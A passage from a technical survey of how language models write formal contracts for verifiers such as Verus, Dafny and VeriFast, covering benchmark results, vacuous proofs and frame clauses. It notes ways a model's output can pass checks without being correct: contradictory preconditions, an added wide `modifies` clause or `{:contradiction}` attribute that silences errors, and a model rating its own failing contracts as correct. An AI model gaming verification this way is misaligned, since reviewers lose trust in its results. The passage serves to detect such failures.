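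Claude's reference contracts also contain over-strict preconditions. One method searches a square grid for a princess, marked `p`. The reference requires the grid to contain a princess, although the code also handles a grid without one. The model trained with the comparison reward dropped that requirement and added a postcondition for the missing case. It could not have made this correction if Yan and colleagues had rewarded only exact matches.

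### Testing preconditions on concrete inputs

Agarwal and colleagues' benchmark uses no reference contracts. Its 581 tasks come from Codeforces, a programming competition website. For each task, a model reads the problem in ordinary language and writes one Verus predicate for valid inputs, which serves as the precondition, and another for correct outputs, which serves as the postcondition. The model can run Verus and revise its work, but it does not write a program that solves the problem.

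The inputs for testing these predicates came from Codeforces. The site's official tests supplied valid inputs, and more inputs came from "hacks", inputs that competitors submit to break each other's programs. Codeforces rejects a hack if its input violates the problem's rules, so the rejected hacks supplied invalid inputs. The median task had 97 valid inputs and 12 invalid ones for testing the precondition.

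Verus contracts are logical formulas that normally cannot run. For each input, the evaluator first has Verus try to prove either that the precondition accepts the input or that the precondition rejects it. If neither proof succeeds, the evaluator compiles the precondition into ordinary Rust and runs it. Agarwal and colleagues extended an existing Verus feature so that more kinds of contracts can be compiled this way.

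| Model | Valid inputs accepted | Invalid inputs rejected | Tasks with every test passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92.6% | 90.9% | 77.8% |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 91.0% | 82.6% | 57.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 70.5% | 67.1% | 51.1% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 35.0% | 32.9% | 25.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 42.2% | 38.0% | 24.3% |
| GLM-5.1 | 37.5% | 35.0% | 21.5% |

The first two columns of figures cover only the precondition, and the last also covers the postcondition. Contracts that do not compile fail every test, which accounts for many of the failures of the three lowest-scoring models.

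All six models did worse on invalid inputs than on valid ones, so their preconditions were more often too weak than too strict. The gap was widest for GPT-5.3 Codex. The models typically left out a structural property of the input or a guarantee that an answer exists. The benchmark probably contributed to the gap, because it gave the models three sample tests with valid data and none with invalid data. Failing these tests could lead a model to correct a precondition that was too strict, but not one that was too weak.

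These results also put an upper limit on the number of contradictory preconditions. A contradictory precondition rejects every valid input, so it scores zero in the first column. If the figures are averages over tasks, Gemini's score of 92.6% means that at most 7.4% of its preconditions, or 43 of the 581, can be contradictory. The limit is 9.0% for GPT-5.3 Codex and 29.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. For the other three models it is between 58% and 65%, which is too high to be informative.

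The true rates are probably much lower, because compilation errors and over-strict preconditions also reduce the score. But this upper limit applies only to this kind of task. The models had no program to verify, so a contradictory precondition could not have helped them get one accepted, and the sample tests could have revealed the contradiction. A model that writes the contract, code and proof together may have neither safeguard.

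Asking a model to review the contracts is an imperfect substitute for testing them. When GPT-5.3 Codex judged 191 of its own contracts that compiled but had failed a test, it marked 49 (25.7%) as correct. The researchers also looked at 187 problems that had a single correct output for each input and for which the model had written a faulty contract. It solved 153 of them in Python, so its mistakes did not come mainly from misunderstanding the problems.

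### Studies of failed proofs

*An Empirical Study of LLM-Generated Specifications for VeriFast* (Fan, Tran and colleagues, June 2026) appears at first to count contradictions directly. It tested three models on VeriFast, a verifier for C and other languages that specialises in programs with pointers. The models were Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o, all older than those in the Verus benchmark. Each model received 303 C functions in three versions, with different amounts of formal specification. VeriFast accepted 855 of the 2,727 outputs (31.4%).

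To find out why outputs failed, the researchers chose 50 functions with low success rates, repaired all 354 failed versions of them by hand, and classified the 1,652 errors they found. They conclude that only a small fraction of the models' specifications are logically inconsistent. They base this on 102 errors, or 6% of the total, of which only 22 were in preconditions, postconditions or the definitions these use.

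The count of 22 covers anything "logically incorrect or insufficient", not only contradictions. The paper's example is a loop invariant that is too weak because it guarantees only that an array has ten elements, when the proof needs ten zeros. More importantly, the researchers looked for errors only in outputs that VeriFast had rejected. A contradictory precondition tends to make an output pass, so most contradictions would be among the 855 accepted outputs.

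Fan and colleagues did compare the contracts in all 2,727 outputs with the intended behaviour. The most relevant are the 909 for which the model had only a description in ordinary language and had to write the contract itself:

| Model's contract compared with the intended one | Outputs |
|---|---|
| Equivalent | 649 |
| Weaker | 114 |
| Stronger | 103 |
| Different in some other way | 43 |

Some of the 260 non-equivalent contracts could have contradictory preconditions, but the labels do not show how many. Each label covers the precondition and postcondition together, so "stronger" could mean an over-strict precondition or a more informative postcondition. The judgements were also difficult, and agreement between the researchers who made them was only fair, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.38 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance).

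Terminology makes the literature harder to interpret. *From Natural Language to Verified Code* (2026), a study of seven open-weight models writing Dafny, uses "vacuous verification" for programs that pass because their specifications are weak or trivial. It detects them by running the code on tests from uDebug, a website for competitive programmers. These tests can reveal wrong code that verified because of a contradictory precondition, but they don't identify the precondition as the cause, and they miss the contradiction if the code is correct. The study used Dafny 4.11.0, which can detect many vacuous proofs automatically, so running that check on the accepted programs could give a more direct count.

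### How an unsatisfiable core reveals a vacuous proof

When Dafny proves a goal, the solver has shown that the assumptions and the negated goal cannot all be true together. Many solvers, including Z3, can also report which of these formulas they used in the proof. These formulas form an unsatisfiable core, a subset that cannot all be true together even without the rest.

Tomb and Joshi describe how Dafny tracks which assumptions and goals a proof uses. Dafny attaches a separate true-or-false variable, here called a switch, to each assumption and goal. An assumption P with switch v becomes v ⇒ P, so the solver can use P only if v is true. A goal P becomes v ∧ P. Dafny then asserts that every switch is true, and the solver returns the switches it needed for the proof.

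For the version of Search that returns 7, with switches s, d and g, the essential part of the problem is:

```text
s ⇒ StrictlySorted(a)
d ⇒ HasDuplicate(a)
¬(g ∧ 7 < a.Length ∧ a[7] = key)
s,  d,  g
```

The third line is the negated goal. The check then proceeds as follows:

1. The solver looks for an array and a key that make all the lines true.
2. Because s and d are true, the array must be strictly ascending and contain a repeated value.
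3. These requirements contradict each other, so the solver reports that the problem is unsatisfiable.
4. It returns a core that contains s and d. It has not needed g.
5. Dafny sees that the goal's switch is missing from the core and warns that the proof rests on contradictory assumptions.

A genuine proof cannot have such a core, because a core without g means that the assumptions contradict each other. Suppose instead that they are consistent, so that some array satisfies them. Setting g to false then makes the third line true whatever the routine returns, so the solver can satisfy the first three lines. Only the statement that g is true prevents this, so every core must include g.

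Dafny has offered this check since version 4.4.0, through the flag `--warn-contradictory-assumptions`. Setting the flag in a project's configuration file makes the warnings appear in the editor. For the Find example, in which a false postcondition makes a caller's proof worthless, Dafny warns about both the false assertion and the check that the index is in range.

Some warnings concern deliberate proofs by contradiction, in which a programmer shows that a case is impossible by deriving something false from it. The programmer can silence the warning by adding `{:contradiction}` to the assertion. A model could add the same attribute to an assertion whose proof is accidentally vacuous, so a reviewer should inspect each use of it.

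### Why the check misses some contradictions

The solver does not guarantee a minimal core. In the example above, s and d are enough, but the solver could also return s, d and g. Dafny would then find the goal in the core and give no warning. Tomb and Joshi report that they have not seen this cause problems in practice, but they did not measure how close the cores are to minimal. They suggest reducing the cores further, which would take more computation, or examining the structure of the solver's proof.

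Even minimal cores would not reveal every contradictory precondition, because a goal can have more than one proof. Suppose a routine requires both x > 5 and x < 3, and its goal is x > 0. The solver can derive a contradiction from the two requirements, which gives a minimal core without the goal. It can also prove the goal from x > 5 alone, which gives a minimal core containing that requirement and the goal. In the second case, Dafny correctly does not report the proof as vacuous, even though no caller can ever use the routine.

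The same thing can happen if somebody adds the duplicate clause to the correct binary search. The solver may still prove everything from the sorting clause and never use the new one. A companion flag, `--warn-redundant-assumptions`, reports assumptions that no proof needed, so it could identify the duplicate clause as unnecessary. The warning would direct the programmer to the right line, though it would not mention a contradiction.

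This second flag can also help with over-strict preconditions. The proof of `Divide100` needs only the fact that `divisor` is not zero, and both `requires` clauses guarantee this. If the solver uses the first clause, Dafny can report the second as unnecessary, which would expose the mistake. If the solver uses the second clause, Dafny may instead report the harmless first one, and a programmer who simply deleted the reported clause would keep the over-strict contract.

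Dafny's warnings about redundant assumptions can flag assertions that the proof needs. Such an assertion is logically unnecessary, but it contains an expression that prompts the solver to use a quantified fact, so the proof fails without it. Tomb and Joshi acknowledge that this can frustrate users.

Neither flag helps if the solver fails to find the contradiction, as can happen with the mistyped `StrictlySorted`. Neither flag can detect a precondition that is too weak, because a missing condition leaves no unused or contradictory clause to report.

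### Cost and results on industrial code

In the Dafny team's early tests, the analysis added about 30% to verification time. Tomb and Joshi measured this overhead more thoroughly in 2025, on four code bases with almost 23,000 proof goals in total.

| Code base | Increase in mean time per query | Change in median time | Failures without the analysis | Failures with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS Encryption SDK | 40% | +1% | 2 | 4 |
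| AWS Cryptographic Material Providers Library | 66% | +3% | 1 | 2 |
| Non-public project | 73% | −4% | 3 | 15 |
| Dafny standard library | 20% | +6% | 0 | 7 |

The difference between the mean and the median shows that a few very hard queries account for most of the extra time. After discarding the fastest 1% and slowest 1% of queries, Tomb and Joshi found an increase of only 3.5% to 9%. They recommend restructuring programs to avoid the hardest queries, which also makes proofs more stable.

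The larger concern is that some proofs fail when the analysis is on. Failures across the four code bases rose from 6 to 28. Tomb and Joshi ran two of the code bases five times with random changes that should not affect the result, such as renaming the solver's variables. In those runs, failures rose from 18 to 85 in the non-public project and from 13 to 42 in the standard library. A failure with the analysis on is therefore not good evidence that a model's program is wrong. It makes sense to verify the program normally and get the warnings from a separate run.

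The analysis produced just over 700 warnings. About three quarters concerned assumptions or assertions that the proofs did not need:

| Type of warning | Number |
|---|---|
| Unnecessary precondition or assumption | 270 |
| Unnecessary intermediate assertion | 267 |
| Contradiction in Dafny's own background axioms | 69 |
| Proof or specification code for impossible cases | 40 |
| Deliberate proof by contradiction | 31 |
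| Explicit `assume false` | 17 |
| Run-time test of a fact already proved | 9 |
| Unreachable program code | 2 |

Programmers use `assume false` to skip a difficult proof, so those 17 warnings mark gaps that somebody left knowingly. The contradiction in the axioms was the most serious mistake the analysis found.

Contradictory preconditions do not appear as a category here either, which is some evidence that they are uncommon in this code, although the check can miss them. It is little evidence about models, because these are established projects, mostly from Amazon, where any reachable verified callers would already have exposed a contradictory precondition. A model's answer to a benchmark problem often has no such callers.

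An older technique, smoke testing, inserts `assert false` at many points in a program. If the verifier can prove that assertion at some point, the code there is unreachable or the assumptions contradict each other. Tomb and Joshi could compare smoke testing with the core-based analysis only on the non-public project, because the smoke-testing tool failed on many of the other programs. Smoke testing took about 11,000 seconds, against 8,400 for the core-based analysis, and produced 2,897 warnings instead of 78. There were too many warnings to sort by hand, and they referred to the intermediate Boogie code instead of the original Dafny.

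Pull request 2307, which proposes adding the core-based method to Verus, was still open in May 2026. Verus users can run a simple manual smoke test by putting `assert(false)` at the start of a function. If Verus accepts the assertion, the function's assumptions are contradictory, but a rejection is only weak evidence that they are consistent. It is more reliable to prove that the precondition accepts a particular realistic input, as the evaluator built by Agarwal and colleagues does for each valid test.

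## What Dafny's modifies and reads clauses promise

Proving that a precondition accepts a realistic input rules out one kind of worthless proof, but the routine can still damage that input while it runs. Whether Dafny catches the damage depends on the frame, the set of memory locations that a routine may write or a function may depend on. Programmers state the first in a `modifies` clause and the second in a `reads` clause.

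### The frame problem

A postcondition constrains only the parts of the final state that it mentions. Kassios (2006), in *Dynamic Frames*, illustrates this with a computation that adds 1 to a variable x. If x′ is the final value of x, the postcondition is

**x′ = x + 1**

A computation that also sets y to zero satisfies this formula. If y and z are the only other variables, the author of the contract can rule out such side effects:

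**x′ = x + 1 ∧ y′ = y ∧ z′ = z**

The two added parts are frame conditions, statements that certain state is the same after a call as before it. A library's author cannot write all of them without knowing which variables every future caller will have. This is the frame problem, which *On the frame problem in procedure specifications* (Borgida, Mylopoulos and Reiter, 1995) had examined a decade earlier. The standard solution is a separate clause that lists what may change, here `modifies x`. This clause implies that each caller's y and z keep their values.

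Pointers complicate this. Kassios describes a module that stores a set of integers S in a private list L. Callers know about S but not L, so the contract for inserting a number has to name S, which implicitly permits changes to L. Suppose a caller defines y as the first element of the list that a pointer p points to. If p points to L, inserting a number at the front of L changes y, even though the caller can see no connection between y and S and would expect y to stay the same.

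Earlier methods avoided this by restricting how programs could share memory, which also ruled out some useful designs. Kassios instead let contracts refer directly to sets of memory locations. A dynamic frame is an expression whose value is such a set, and the value can change as the program runs. If y depends only on locations in g, and f and g have no location in common, then a computation that writes only in f or in newly allocated memory cannot change y. The programmer can state and prove that f and g are disjoint wherever a proof needs it, so the language does not have to forbid sharing everywhere.

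*An Automatic Verifier for Java-Like Programs Based on Dynamic Frames* describes a tool that applies this idea by giving each method an upper bound on the locations it reads or writes. Similarly, Dafny's `modifies` clause limits what a method may write, and its `reads` clause limits what a function's value may depend on.

Dafny objects made of several parts usually have a field called `Repr`, which holds the set of those parts and exists only for verification. A method that changes a linked list can then declare `modifies Repr`. The frames of two lists also have to stay disjoint, because if a call could add another list's nodes to this list's `Repr`, the next call could overwrite them. Kassios prevents this by requiring that a frame grow only through newly allocated memory. The Dafny equivalent is `ensures fresh(Repr - old(Repr))`, where `old` refers to the state on entry and `fresh` means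 newly allocated.

### How Dafny treats a call

Arrays and objects live in a region of memory called the heap. For a call `r := M(x)`, where W is the `modifies` set of M, Dafny takes two steps between proving the precondition and assuming the postcondition:

```text
forget r and the contents of everything in W
keep the contents of all other existing objects
```

Suppose a caller creates two separate arrays, `a` containing [2, 5, 9] and `b` containing [1], and then executes `r := Search(a, 5)`. The table shows what the contract implies after the call, with and without a `modifies` clause.

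| After the call | No `modifies` clause | `modifies a` |
|---|---|---|
| Contents of `a` | [2, 5, 9] | Unknown |
| Length of `a` | 3 | 3 |
| Is `a` still sorted? | Yes | Unknown |
| Contents of `b` | [1] | [1] |
| Possible values of `r` | 1 | 0, 1, 2 or any negative number |

Dafny can still prove the contents of `b` in the last column because the caller created `a` and `b` separately. If the caller had received them as parameters, both could refer to the same array, and the caller would need a precondition such as `a != b` for the same proof.

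Dafny can treat everything outside W as unchanged by a call only if the body doesn't modify it. Dafny therefore checks that every write in the body stays within W, and that every method the body calls has a frame within W. CPROVER's *Assigns Clauses* describes the same two steps for CBMC, a verifier for C. CBMC replaces a call with assignments of arbitrary values to the assignable locations, and separately checks that the function assigns to nothing else.

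According to the Dafny FAQ, a loop without its own `modifies` clause inherits that of the enclosing method. If the loop writes to the heap, a wide frame means Dafny discards more facts about the heap at each iteration, and the programmer needs more invariants. The binary search loop writes only to local variables, so adding `modifies a` to the correct version of Search would not break its proof, and the verification result would not show that the clause is unnecessary.

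### An omitted clause permits no writes

A Dafny method without a `modifies` clause may not change anything that existed before the call. The Dafny manual defines the frame of such a method as the empty set, and there is no wildcard for "everything". Dafny would reject the original Search if its body contained `a[0] := key`. UCF's *The Modifies Clause* explains that Larch/C++, an older specification language, had the same default.

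The method may still write to objects it allocates itself, so Search could fill a scratch array without a `modifies` clause. It could not write to `a`, even temporarily. A well-known version of linear search puts the key in the last position, so that the loop always finds it and needs no bounds check, and then restores the original element. The array ends up unchanged, but Dafny still requires `modifies a` because the clause also covers writes that are later undone.

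So when Dafny checks a body, it reports any write that needs a `modifies` clause and lacks one. Unwanted writes can still pass if the clause is wider than the task requires and the postcondition does not relate the final state to the initial one. A model can easily introduce such a clause while repairing its own code. If the code writes to the array `a` and Dafny reports that the write is outside the frame, adding `modifies a` removes the error.

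Dafny itself can also supply a wide frame. In a class marked with the experimental `{:autocontracts}` attribute, Dafny adds `modifies Repr` to each ordinary method that has no `modifies` clause, unless it classifies the method as a simple query. Those methods may then write to any part of the object.

### A Search that overwrites the array

The following version has the original precondition and both original `ensures` clauses:

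```dafny
method Search(a: array<int>, key: int) returns (pos: int)
  requires StrictlySorted(a)
  modifies a
  ensures pos >= 0 ==> pos < a.Length && a[pos] == key
  ensures pos < 0 ==> forall i :: 0 <= i < a.Length ==> a[i] != key
{
  if a.Length == 0 {
    return -1;
  }
  a[0] := key;
  return 0;
}
```

An empty array contains no keys, so −1 is correct. For any other array, the method writes the key into the first position and reports that it found the key there. If A stands for the contents of the array on entry and A[0 := key] for the same contents with the first element replaced, Dafny has to prove

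**0 < a.Length ∧ A[0 := key][0] = key**

The `if` statement guarantees the first part. The second part is true because reading an element straight after writing it gives the value just written.

The `ensures` clauses are worded as before, but their meaning has changed. In a postcondition, `a[pos]` is the element when the method returns. In the original contract, this was also the element when the method was called, because Search could not write to the array. With `modifies a`, the two can differ, and the postcondition describes only the element at return.

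A search of [2, 5, 9] for 4 should return a negative number, but this version returns 0 and changes the array to [4, 5, 9]. A search of the original array for 9 should return 2, but it again returns 0 and changes the array to [9, 5, 9], which is no longer sorted.

Dafny's check for contradictory assumptions finds nothing wrong because the proof is valid. Many arrays satisfy the precondition, and the postcondition holds for all of them. The check for redundant assumptions is more useful. The proof never uses `StrictlySorted(a)`, so Dafny can report that clause as unnecessary, which is odd for a binary search. But the warning would point to the precondition, and a programmer might delete the clause.

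Verifying a caller would expose a contradictory precondition, but it may not expose this defect. A `Main` method can create the array [2, 5, 9], search it for 4 and print the result. `Main` needs no `modifies` clause because it allocated the array itself. The whole program verifies, but it prints 0 when run, even though 4 was not in the array `Main` created.

A caller that searches the same array twice gets an error at the second call, because Dafny can no longer prove that the array is sorted. A caller that received the array as a parameter gets an error unless its own frame includes the array. Adding `modifies a` to that caller removes the error, but it also permits the caller to overwrite the array, so the caller's own callers can no longer rely on the array's contents.

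An ordinary test can catch the defect if it compares the result with a known answer, such as a negative number when searching for 4. A test that only checks whether `a[r]` equals the key after the call will pass, because it repeats the mistake in the contract. A test that searches [2, 5, 9] for 2 will also pass, since writing 2 over 2 changes nothing and 0 is the right answer.

### Repairing the contract

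The best repair for Search is to delete `modifies a`. Binary search doesn't need to write to the array, and without the clause, Dafny rejects the body that overwrites `a`.

If the method has to write temporarily, as in the linear search trick, the author can keep the clause and add a frame condition:

```dafny
  modifies a
  ensures forall i :: 0 <= i < a.Length ==> a[i] == old(a[i])
```

Dafny also has a shorthand, `unchanged(a)`. The overwriting body fails verification with either version, because Dafny would have to prove that the key equals the original first element. Callers can also prove what the wide frame had prevented them from proving, namely that the array still contains [2, 5, 9], that it is still sorted, and that a search for 5 can only return 1.

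`old` affects only heap reads inside its parentheses, so their position matters. The parameter `a` is a reference to an array, and that reference never changes, so `old(a)` is just `a`. The condition `a[i] == old(a)[i]` therefore compares each element with itself and is always true. Dafny warns that this use of `old` has no effect, but a body that scrambles the array still satisfies the condition.

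Another partial repair is to put `old` into the existing postcondition, so that it requires `old(a[pos]) == key` for a non-negative result and `old(a[i]) != key` for every `i` otherwise. This makes the answer correct for the original array, but the method could still find the right index and then fill the array with zeros. A contract that permits writes needs to describe the final state as well as the answer.

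Sometimes a routine really does have to change something, and the author can narrow the frame. Suppose Search belongs to a class with a field `data` for the array and a field `lookups` that counts searches. With `modifies this`, the method may write both fields. It cannot write to the elements of the existing array, because that array is a separate object. But it can allocate a new one-element array containing the key, store it in `data`, and return 0, which satisfies a postcondition about `data`. Dafny lets the author name a single field with a backquote:

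```dafny
  modifies `lookups
```

The method can now increase the counter but cannot replace the array. Naming the field is also shorter than allowing writes to the whole object and listing every field that must not change. In the Dafny manual's example, a method that increments one field of a six-field object needs either five `unchanged` conditions or one backquoted name.

There is no equivalent for a single array element. A routine that stores a value at position `i` has to declare `modifies a`, and its author has to add a condition for the rest of the array:

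```dafny
  ensures forall j :: 0 <= j < a.Length && j != i ==> a[j] == old(a[j])
```

Without this line, the routine could store the value at `i` and erase everything else.

The author can also avoid the problem by changing the parameter's type. Dafny's `seq<int>` is an immutable value, like a number, rather than a region of memory. If Search took a sequence, its body could not overwrite the caller's data, even with a `modifies` clause. This suits specifications and small programs, but copying an array into a sequence before each call would take longer than the binary search.

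### What reads clauses are for

A Dafny function cannot write to the heap, so it has no `modifies` clause. It may need a `reads` clause, such as the `reads a` in `StrictlySorted`.

Callers rely on the `reads` clause after a write. Suppose a caller knows that `StrictlySorted(a)` is true and then changes an element of a different array, `b`. The predicate depends only on `a`, so it still holds. This is Kassios's rule about disjoint frames, where one frame comes from the predicate's `reads` clause and the other from the write. If the frames overlap, Dafny has to prove the property again.

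The default depends on the kind of routine:

| Routine | No `reads` clause | No `modifies` clause |
|---|---|---|
| Function or predicate | May read no mutable heap memory | Always the case |
| Method | May read anything | May write only to new objects |

Deleting `reads a` from `StrictlySorted` causes an error because the predicate then reads array elements outside its frame. Dafny applies the same check to a function's precondition and to the `reads` clause itself. Methods don't need a `reads` clause because callers rely on the postcondition for a method's result and don't need to know whether a later write would have changed it. A programmer can still restrict what a method reads, for example to show that it can safely run at the same time as other code.

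A function with the wildcard clause `reads *` may depend on the whole heap. This is sound, meaning that it does not let Dafny prove anything false. But after any write to the heap, even to an unrelated array, callers can no longer use the clause to conclude that the function's value is unchanged.

For `StrictlySorted` the loss would often be small. Its definition is short and visible, so Dafny can unfold it, establish that it concerns only the elements of `a`, and prove the property again. Dafny can't do this if the definition is hidden, and the approach is much less useful if the function is recursive, because the solver would have to unfold the definition many times. The Dafny manual warns that in many cases, particularly for recursive functions, a function with unrestricted reads is almost impossible to use.

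An over-wide `reads` clause is therefore less dangerous than an over-wide `modifies` clause. It can make a correct program fail verification, but it does not let a wrong search pass, because the function's definition still fixes its value.

### False frames on external methods

Omitting a clause is safe when Dafny has a body to check against the resulting frame. A trusted declaration has no body, but Dafny still gives it an empty frame by default and assumes that frame when verifying callers, even if the real code writes to memory.

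A page on Dafny's wiki shows how quickly this can lead to a contradiction. A class called `StringMap` represents a dictionary implemented in C#. Its field `content` models the dictionary's entries for verification. A new dictionary is empty, and the postcondition of the method `Put` requires `content` to equal its old value with one entry added or replaced. The first version of `Put` has no `modifies` clause. If a program creates a dictionary and adds an entry, Dafny can reason as follows:

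1. Before the call to `Put`, `content` is empty.
2. `Put` has an empty frame, so `content` is still empty afterwards.
3. According to the postcondition, `content` now has one entry.
4. An empty map cannot have an entry, so the assumptions are contradictory.

From there, Dafny can prove `false` and any other assertion after the call. The postcondition describes the C# method sensibly, but the missing clause made it impossible to satisfy. A call avoids the contradiction only if the dictionary already holds the same value under that key, because then the call changes nothing.

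Adding `modifies this` to `Put` removes the contradiction, but `content` is still an ordinary field, so a caller can assign to it directly. A program could set `content` to include an entry it never added to the dictionary, and Dafny would verify code that relies on that entry while the real C# dictionary stayed empty. The wiki page therefore replaces the field with a function, `content()`, which callers cannot assign to.

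The contradiction returns if the author forgets the `reads this` clause that the function `content()` needs. Without it, `content()` can depend only on the dictionary's identity, not its state, so its value must be the same before and after `Put`, even though `Put` has the right `modifies` clause.

A lookup function called `Get` can fail in the same way. Its postcondition requires it to succeed exactly when the key is in the dictionary. Without a `reads` clause, `Get` must always return the same result for the same dictionary and key, even after the dictionary changes. But the key is missing before `Put` and present after it, so no function could satisfy the contract. Dafny would have reported the missing clause if `Get` had a body, but it assumes that an external function's `reads` clause is correct.

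The dummy implementations recommended on the wiki page expose all three omissions. A dummy `Put` that updates a private field fails without `modifies this`, and dummies for `content` and `Get` fail without `reads this`. The programmer also has to compile the program with the module that contains the dummies. Otherwise Dafny does not report a routine that has no dummy, because the routine was originally declared external.

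In the wiki's example, the dummy satisfies a contract that the real code does not. The final contract for `Put` lets a new value replace an old one under the same key, and the dummy does that. The C# version calls the dictionary's `Add` method, which raises an exception if the key already exists. The example program stores only one entry, so it runs without error.

False frames that cause no contradiction are harder to detect. Consider an external method that shuffles an array, declared without any clauses:

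```dafny
method {:extern} Shuffle(a: array<int>)
```

Suppose a program shuffles a sorted array and then calls the correct `Search`. Dafny assumes that `Shuffle` leaves the array unchanged, so it accepts the call to `Search` even though the array is probably no longer sorted. The assumptions are false but consistent, because a method that does nothing would satisfy them. Neither checking for contradictory assumptions nor verifying a dummy `Shuffle` with an empty body would reveal the error. Dafny's option for testing external contracts at run time wouldn't reveal it either, because `Shuffle` has no `ensures` clause to test.

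Adding `modifies a` fixes this example. In general, someone has to read the external code or its documentation and list everything it can write. Because `modifies` has no wildcard, the author cannot declare as a precaution that the external method may change anything.

The same risk applies to methods marked `{:axiom}` that have no body. Dafny also allows a method without a body in an abstract module, which leaves some definitions for a later module to supply. If a later module supplies the body, Dafny checks it against the frame as usual.

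### Effects outside the heap

Even an accurate frame covers only the heap. Printing a line, sending a message and deleting a file affect the world without writing to a Dafny object. For example, the dummy `Put` on the wiki prints a message each time it runs, and Dafny accepts it even though its contract does not mention output.

A method with no `modifies` clause can still have side effects. For example, a search method could print every key it receives, or call an external method that sends the keys over a network, as long as the external method's contract lists no heap writes.

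Dafny controls printing separately, through the option `--track-print-effects`, which allows only methods marked `{:print}` to print. For files and networks, programmers can create an object that represents the external state and list it in the `modifies` clause of every method that affects that state. `StringMap` represents the C# dictionary this way. This approach works only if the author of each external contract remembers to include the object.

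### Different defaults in JML and ACSL

Other specification languages, such as JML for Java and ACSL for C, treat a missing clause differently. This matters to anyone who reviews contracts in more than one language. Verus does not need a general `modifies` clause for ordinary arguments, because Rust's mutable references already mark what a function may change.

| Language | Missing clause, body available | Missing clause, no body |
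|---|---|---|
| Dafny | No existing object may change, and Dafny checks this | Callers assume that no existing object changes |
| JML | Anything may change | Anything may change |
| ACSL | Tools estimate what may change | Anything may change |

The JML clause is `assignable`. The *Java Modeling Language (JML) Reference Manual* (Cok, Leavens and Ulbrich, 2026) gives `assignable \everything` as the default for a method with no specification, including a library method whose source code is also unavailable. It describes such defaults as sound but "too general to be useful", because any implementation satisfies them and callers learn almost nothing from them. The exception is a method declared pure, which by default may not assign to anything.

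The default also applies when a method has a specification but no `assignable` clause. In an example from the OpenJML tutorial, a class has two counters and a method increments the first. Without an `assignable` clause, the verifier has to assume that the method may have changed the second as well.

ACSL's frame clause is `assigns`, and according to Frama-C's *acsl 1.24*, omitting it leaves the frame unspecified. If the function has a body, tools should compute a set that includes every location it might modify. If it has only a declaration, it might modify everything, so the manual calls a contract for such a function mandatory in practice. The manual's binary search has the clause `assigns \nothing`.

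A Java version of Search with no `assignable` clause, or a C version with no `assigns` clause, could therefore overwrite the array and still meet its postcondition. In Dafny, the overwriting body won't verify until someone adds a `modifies` clause. A reviewer looking for this defect should be suspicious of unnecessary `modifies` clauses in Dafny and of missing frame clauses in JML and ACSL.

For external code, the JML and ACSL default is more cautious than Dafny's. If `Shuffle` were a Java library method without a specification, a verifier following the JML default would assume that the method might have changed the array, and would report that it could not prove the precondition of the next search. That report might be a nuisance if the method were harmless, but here it would reveal a mistake that Dafny misses.

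The languages also differ on temporary changes. The Dafny manual notes that ACSL permits a function to write to a location outside its frame if it restores the original value before it returns. The linear search that temporarily overwrites the last position of the array could therefore have the clause `assigns \nothing` in ACSL, whereas in Dafny it needs `modifies a` and a frame condition. JML defines `assignable` as a limit on all writes, but KeY, one of its verifiers, accepts temporary writes outside the frame.

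## How Verus contracts constrain mutation and other side effects

Verus has no counterpart to Dafny's `modifies` clause for ordinary Rust code. The types of a function's parameters limit what it may write, and Rust's type checker enforces those limits without the solver. According to the Verus guide, Verus deliberately leaves most questions about memory and aliasing to type checking so that the solver can treat the code much like a program without mutable state.

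### What each kind of reference permits

A Rust function can receive data in three ways. It can take the value itself, and the caller then either keeps a separate copy or can no longer use the value. It can take a shared reference, `&T`, which for ordinary types lets it read the data but not change it. Or it can take a mutable reference, `&mut T`, which lets it change any of the data the reference points to.

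Rust also prevents a program from using a mutable reference while another usable reference to the same data exists. *VerusBelt* (Hance, Elbeheiry and colleagues, 2026), a machine-checked soundness proof for a large part of Verus's type system, gives an example of how this rule helps in a proof. A function receives a shared reference `x` and a mutable reference `y`. It reads `x`, writes 20 to `y`, calls another function, and reads `x` again. Verus proves that the two reads give the same value, even though the other function has no contract. For two array parameters, Dafny would need the precondition `a != b`.

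The types do not show which data behind a mutable reference stays unchanged. Verus ignores the body of a called function, so after the call it can assume only what the postcondition guarantees about that data. Everything else behind the reference may have changed. This is like JML's default, but it applies only to arguments passed as mutable.

### The state before and after a call

A postcondition about a mutable reference has to distinguish two values. In current versions of Verus, as Verus' *Mutable references* explains, `old(x)` refers to the state when the function starts and `final(x)` to the state when it has finished with the reference. A function that takes money out of an account could have this contract:

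```rust
fn withdraw(balance: &mut u64, amount: u64)
    requires
        amount <= *balance,
    ensures
        *final(balance) == *old(balance) - amount,
{
    *balance = *balance - amount;
}
```

`*balance` means the value behind the reference `balance`. In the precondition, plain `*balance` is unambiguous because only the initial value exists. In a postcondition, Verus requires the author to specify the initial value with `old` or the final value with `final`.

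This notation is recent. An older guide page, Verus' *Requires and ensures with mutable references*, uses plain `*x` in the postcondition for the updated value. The developers later removed that meaning because it conflicted with the formal theory they had adopted. In April 2026 the standard library, Verus' *vstd 0.0.0-2026-04-20-1748* (2026), still used the older notation for most functions and restricted `final` to an experimental mode. Much of the Verus code in language models' training data therefore probably uses the older notation. An old contract should produce an error in a current version, which is safer than silently changing meaning.

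`final` is also useful when a function returns a mutable reference, because the caller can keep writing through it after the function has returned. The guide's `vec_index_mut` takes a mutable reference to a vector and returns one to the element at position `i`. This postcondition relates the two:

```rust
final(vec)@ == old(vec)@.update(i as int, *final(element))
```

Here `element` is the returned reference, and `@` gives an object's view, its abstract mathematical value, which for a vector is the sequence of its elements. The postcondition equates the final sequence with the original one, except that position `i` holds whatever the caller eventually leaves there. This relationship holds when the function returns, even though that value is not yet known. If the caller starts with [10, 20] and writes 200 to position 1, Verus can prove that the length is still 2 and the first element is still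 10.

Hance and colleagues show that Verus could prove anything if verification-only code could compute freely with a variable's future value. For example, a program could borrow a variable, add 1 to the variable's final value, and write the result back through the reference. The variable would then equal itself plus 1, which is a contradiction. Hance and colleagues prevent this by stopping such computations from depending on future values.

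### A Search that changes the vector

The following Rust version of Search takes a mutable reference that it does not need. It returns `Some(i)` if it finds the key at position `i`. If the key is absent, it returns `None`, which Rust code usually uses instead of a negative number.

```rust
spec fn strictly_sorted(s: Seq<i32>) -> bool {
    forall|i: int, j: int| 0 <= i < j < s.len() ==> s[i] < s[j]
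}

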